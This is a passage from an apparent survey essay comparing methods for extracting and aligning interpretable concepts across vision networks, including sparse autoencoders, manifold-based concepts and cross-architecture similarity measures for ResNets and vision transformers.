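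### Whether one SAE recipe is neutral

Using the same SAE recipe for all six networks is fair only if the recipe suits them equally. The SAEs explained between 71% and 90% of the variance in the activations. SigLIP's SAE had the best reconstruction but nearly the worst click score, so a poor fit to the activations doesn't explain the ranking.

The researchers also trained a second SAE for each network from a different random start. About 84% of DINOv2's features had a close match in the second dictionary, but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's did. Counting only the features with a match changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points, and both label-trained networks still scored higher than the other four.

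These checks address random variation in SAE training, but not the assumptions both SAEs share. Every SAE used the same number of entries per token (k = 38), which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. If DINOv2's concepts have more dimensions than ViT-B's, both of its SAEs could break them into pieces that people find hard to locate. Repeating the study with another type of SAE, or with several values of k, would test this.

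The choice of features may matter even more. Participants saw only features that were important for classifying ImageNet photographs, which is the kind of task that networks trained on labels have learned to do. They might never have seen a DINOv2 feature for depth, even if it were easy to understand. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that the features foundation models use to classify ImageNet objects are harder to interpret.

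### Concepts as curved regions

A method that assumes less about the shape of a concept might be less biased. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) defines a concept as a manifold in activation space, which may be curved and have any number of dimensions. The paper compares four transformers with the same architecture but different training. One learned from labels, and the others were CLIP, DINO (a forerunner of DINOv2) and MAE, which learned to fill in missing parts of images.

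Their method first compresses the activations to at most 50 dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together. A clustering algorithm then looks for dense groups of points and gives each token a score for its closeness to each group. Two networks have different activation spaces, so it makes no sense to compare positions directly. The researchers compare pairs of tokens instead:

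alignment = 1 − average of |a(i, j) − b(i, j)|

Here a(i, j) measures how similar the concept scores of tokens i and j are in one network, b(i, j) does the same for the other network, and the average is over all pairs. Suppose every token belongs fully to one concept. If one network groups tokens 1 and 2 and separates 3, while the other groups 2 and 3 and separates 1, the groupings match on only one of the three pairs, tokens 1 and 3, which are separate in both networks. The alignment is therefore 1/3.

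This score also needs a baseline. Two unrelated divisions of the tokens into 100 equal groups would still agree on about 98% of pairs, because both would separate almost every pair. The scores are therefore more useful for comparisons than as absolute values, though a difference in the number of concepts can distort even those.

To check the definition, Vielhaben and colleagues assumed that each layer of a network should be most similar to an adjacent layer. The table shows the share of layers for which this held when layers were compared using patch tokens.

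| Definition of a concept | Labels | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single directions (PCA) | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Flat subspaces (MCD) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Spherical clusters (k-means) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Manifolds | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Manifolds did well on every network, but single directions beat them on DINO, and spherical clusters tied with them on two networks. Most of the remaining gaps between manifolds and spherical clusters were about one layer. On the class token, manifolds had a clearer advantage and came first for all four networks.

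The single-direction method illustrates the general problem. It passed the check perfectly on DINO but failed it for more than half the layers of the label-trained network, which has the same architecture. Someone who tested the method only on DINO would have had no reason to distrust it.

Across the four networks, early layers were more alike than late ones, and DINO and MAE were more like each other than like the other two. In the sixth layer, DINO and MAE shared concepts for blurriness and zebra stripes. Concepts for vertical textures and for fountains or fog had no good match.

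In the eleventh of twelve layers, CLIP, DINO and MAE kept related concepts, such as those for dogs, close together, but the label-trained network did so much less. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that training on labels may push similar classes apart to avoid confusion. This is hard to reconcile with the human study, in which the label-trained networks had the clearest features, and networks with clear features tended to have a coarse sense of similarity like people's. Both results could be right, since a network can have clear concepts and still scatter related ones. But UMAP also distorted the label-trained network's late layers much more than those of the other networks. The researchers warn that the clusters there are less trustworthy, and some of the scatter may come from UMAP itself.

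### Concepts that several networks share

The study of six networks and the comparison of manifolds both covered only transformers. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares different architectures, including several ResNet-50s, two vision transformers and three image generators. The method correlates the activation maps of units in different networks over the same images, and keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches. Typically about 50 concepts remained, such as the colour red, outlines and people's heads. Very different networks can evidently learn the same concepts, even without labels. But the method discards every unit without a match, so it can't show how much the networks don't share.

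Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted such matches in transformers of increasing size. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend, so the search procedure alone doesn't produce the pattern. Neurons without a match may still represent shared concepts, because two networks can mix the same concepts differently across their neurons.

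Learning one dictionary of concepts for several networks avoids relying on single neurons. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth et al., 2025) did this for DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on labels. An encoder turns one network's activations into concept values, and three decoders are trained to reconstruct the activations of all three networks from those values. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 entries were active about equally often in every network, and a few were active almost only in one. DINOv2 had entries for lines converging towards a vanishing point and for other signs of depth, while SigLIP had an entry for both star shapes and the written word "star".

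These differences make sense given how the networks were trained. DINOv2 learned to produce consistent outputs for different views of an image, and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All three networks are transformers, so the concepts they don't share are not evidence of a difference between architectures.

A shared dictionary also encourages networks to use the same entries. Only 23% to 38% of its entries, depending on the network, closely matched an entry in an ordinary SAE trained on that network alone. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) goes further and forces all the networks to use the same entries for each image. Suppose DINO's scores for three entries are 5, 1 and 0, CLIP's are 1, 2 and 3, and only one entry may be active. Separately, DINO would use the first entry and CLIP the third. SPARC adds the scores to get 6, 3 and 3, so both networks use the first.

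In a test of how well concepts align across networks, SPARC scored 0.80 and the universal SAE 0.22, where 1 is perfect. SPARC's high alignment is useful for translating between networks, which is its purpose, but it doesn't measure how similar the networks were to begin with, because SPARC's constraint produces much of the agreement.

### A ResNet and a transformer

The same extractor can run on both architectures. *SALVE* (2025) trained SAEs on a ResNet-18 and on ViT-B/16 and found features for particular classes in both, with heatmaps that fell on the right objects, such as a church. But this doesn't show whether the two networks have the same concepts.

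Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, made a more direct comparison, which included a ResNet-50 and a small transformer, ViT-S, with similar accuracy (79.8% and 81.3%). They factorise each network's activations as A ≈ ZD and ask whether the other network's activations can predict Z:

Z₁ ≈ A₂W

The weights W come from a regression that favours using few neurons. The similarity of a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual values on new images.

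A test with a known answer gave the expected result. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on bird photographs in which a pink square often marked one species, and another on photographs in which the square appeared at random. The first network had a concept for the square, and its similarity to any concept in the second was about zero. Two other concepts for the same species were highly similar across the two networks.

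Most concepts of the ResNet-50 and ViT-S had similarities above 0.6, but some important ones had no good counterpart. For "barbell", the ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting weights, but the best prediction of it from ViT-S responded too much to weight plates and too little to people. For "strawberry", ViT-S had a concept for mixed fruit that the ResNet-50 could not reproduce.

These differences could come from how the networks were trained rather than from convolution and attention. ViT-S was first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, while the ResNet-50 was trained only on the standard one. Kondapaneni and colleagues also compared pairs of ResNet-18s. Changing the random initialization made little difference, but adding photographs of cars to one network's training set produced many more dissimilar concepts, and pre-training on ImageNet produced the most.

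The researchers also extracted concepts differently from each network. For the ResNet-50, they averaged the activations over all positions and used a non-negative factorisation. For ViT-S, they used only the class token and allowed negative numbers in the dictionary because the network has negative activations. The concept of hands lifting weights may therefore exist in the patch tokens, where the regression could not find it. When the researchers extracted 20 concepts per class instead of 10, the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately, so the number of concepts that only one network has depends on how many are extracted.

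Roughly the first half of the ResNet-50's layers were most similar to the first four blocks of ViT-S. This difference may come from the architectures, because attention can combine distant parts of an image from the first block. It concerns where in the network concepts appear more than which concepts the networks learn.

Separating the effects of architecture from those of training requires comparing networks trained in the same way. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes such a study by Conwell and colleagues, which compared how well networks predict activity in the part of the human brain that recognises objects. With matched training, convolutional networks and vision transformers did about equally well, and the training objective and the images mattered more than the architecture. Two networks could predict brain activity equally well with different concepts, so the study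 doesn't settle whether architecture affects concepts. Researchers could test this with the same design, by training several networks of each architecture on the same images with the same objective. They would call a concept specific to transformers only if more than one extractor found it in all of the transformers and none of the convolutional networks.
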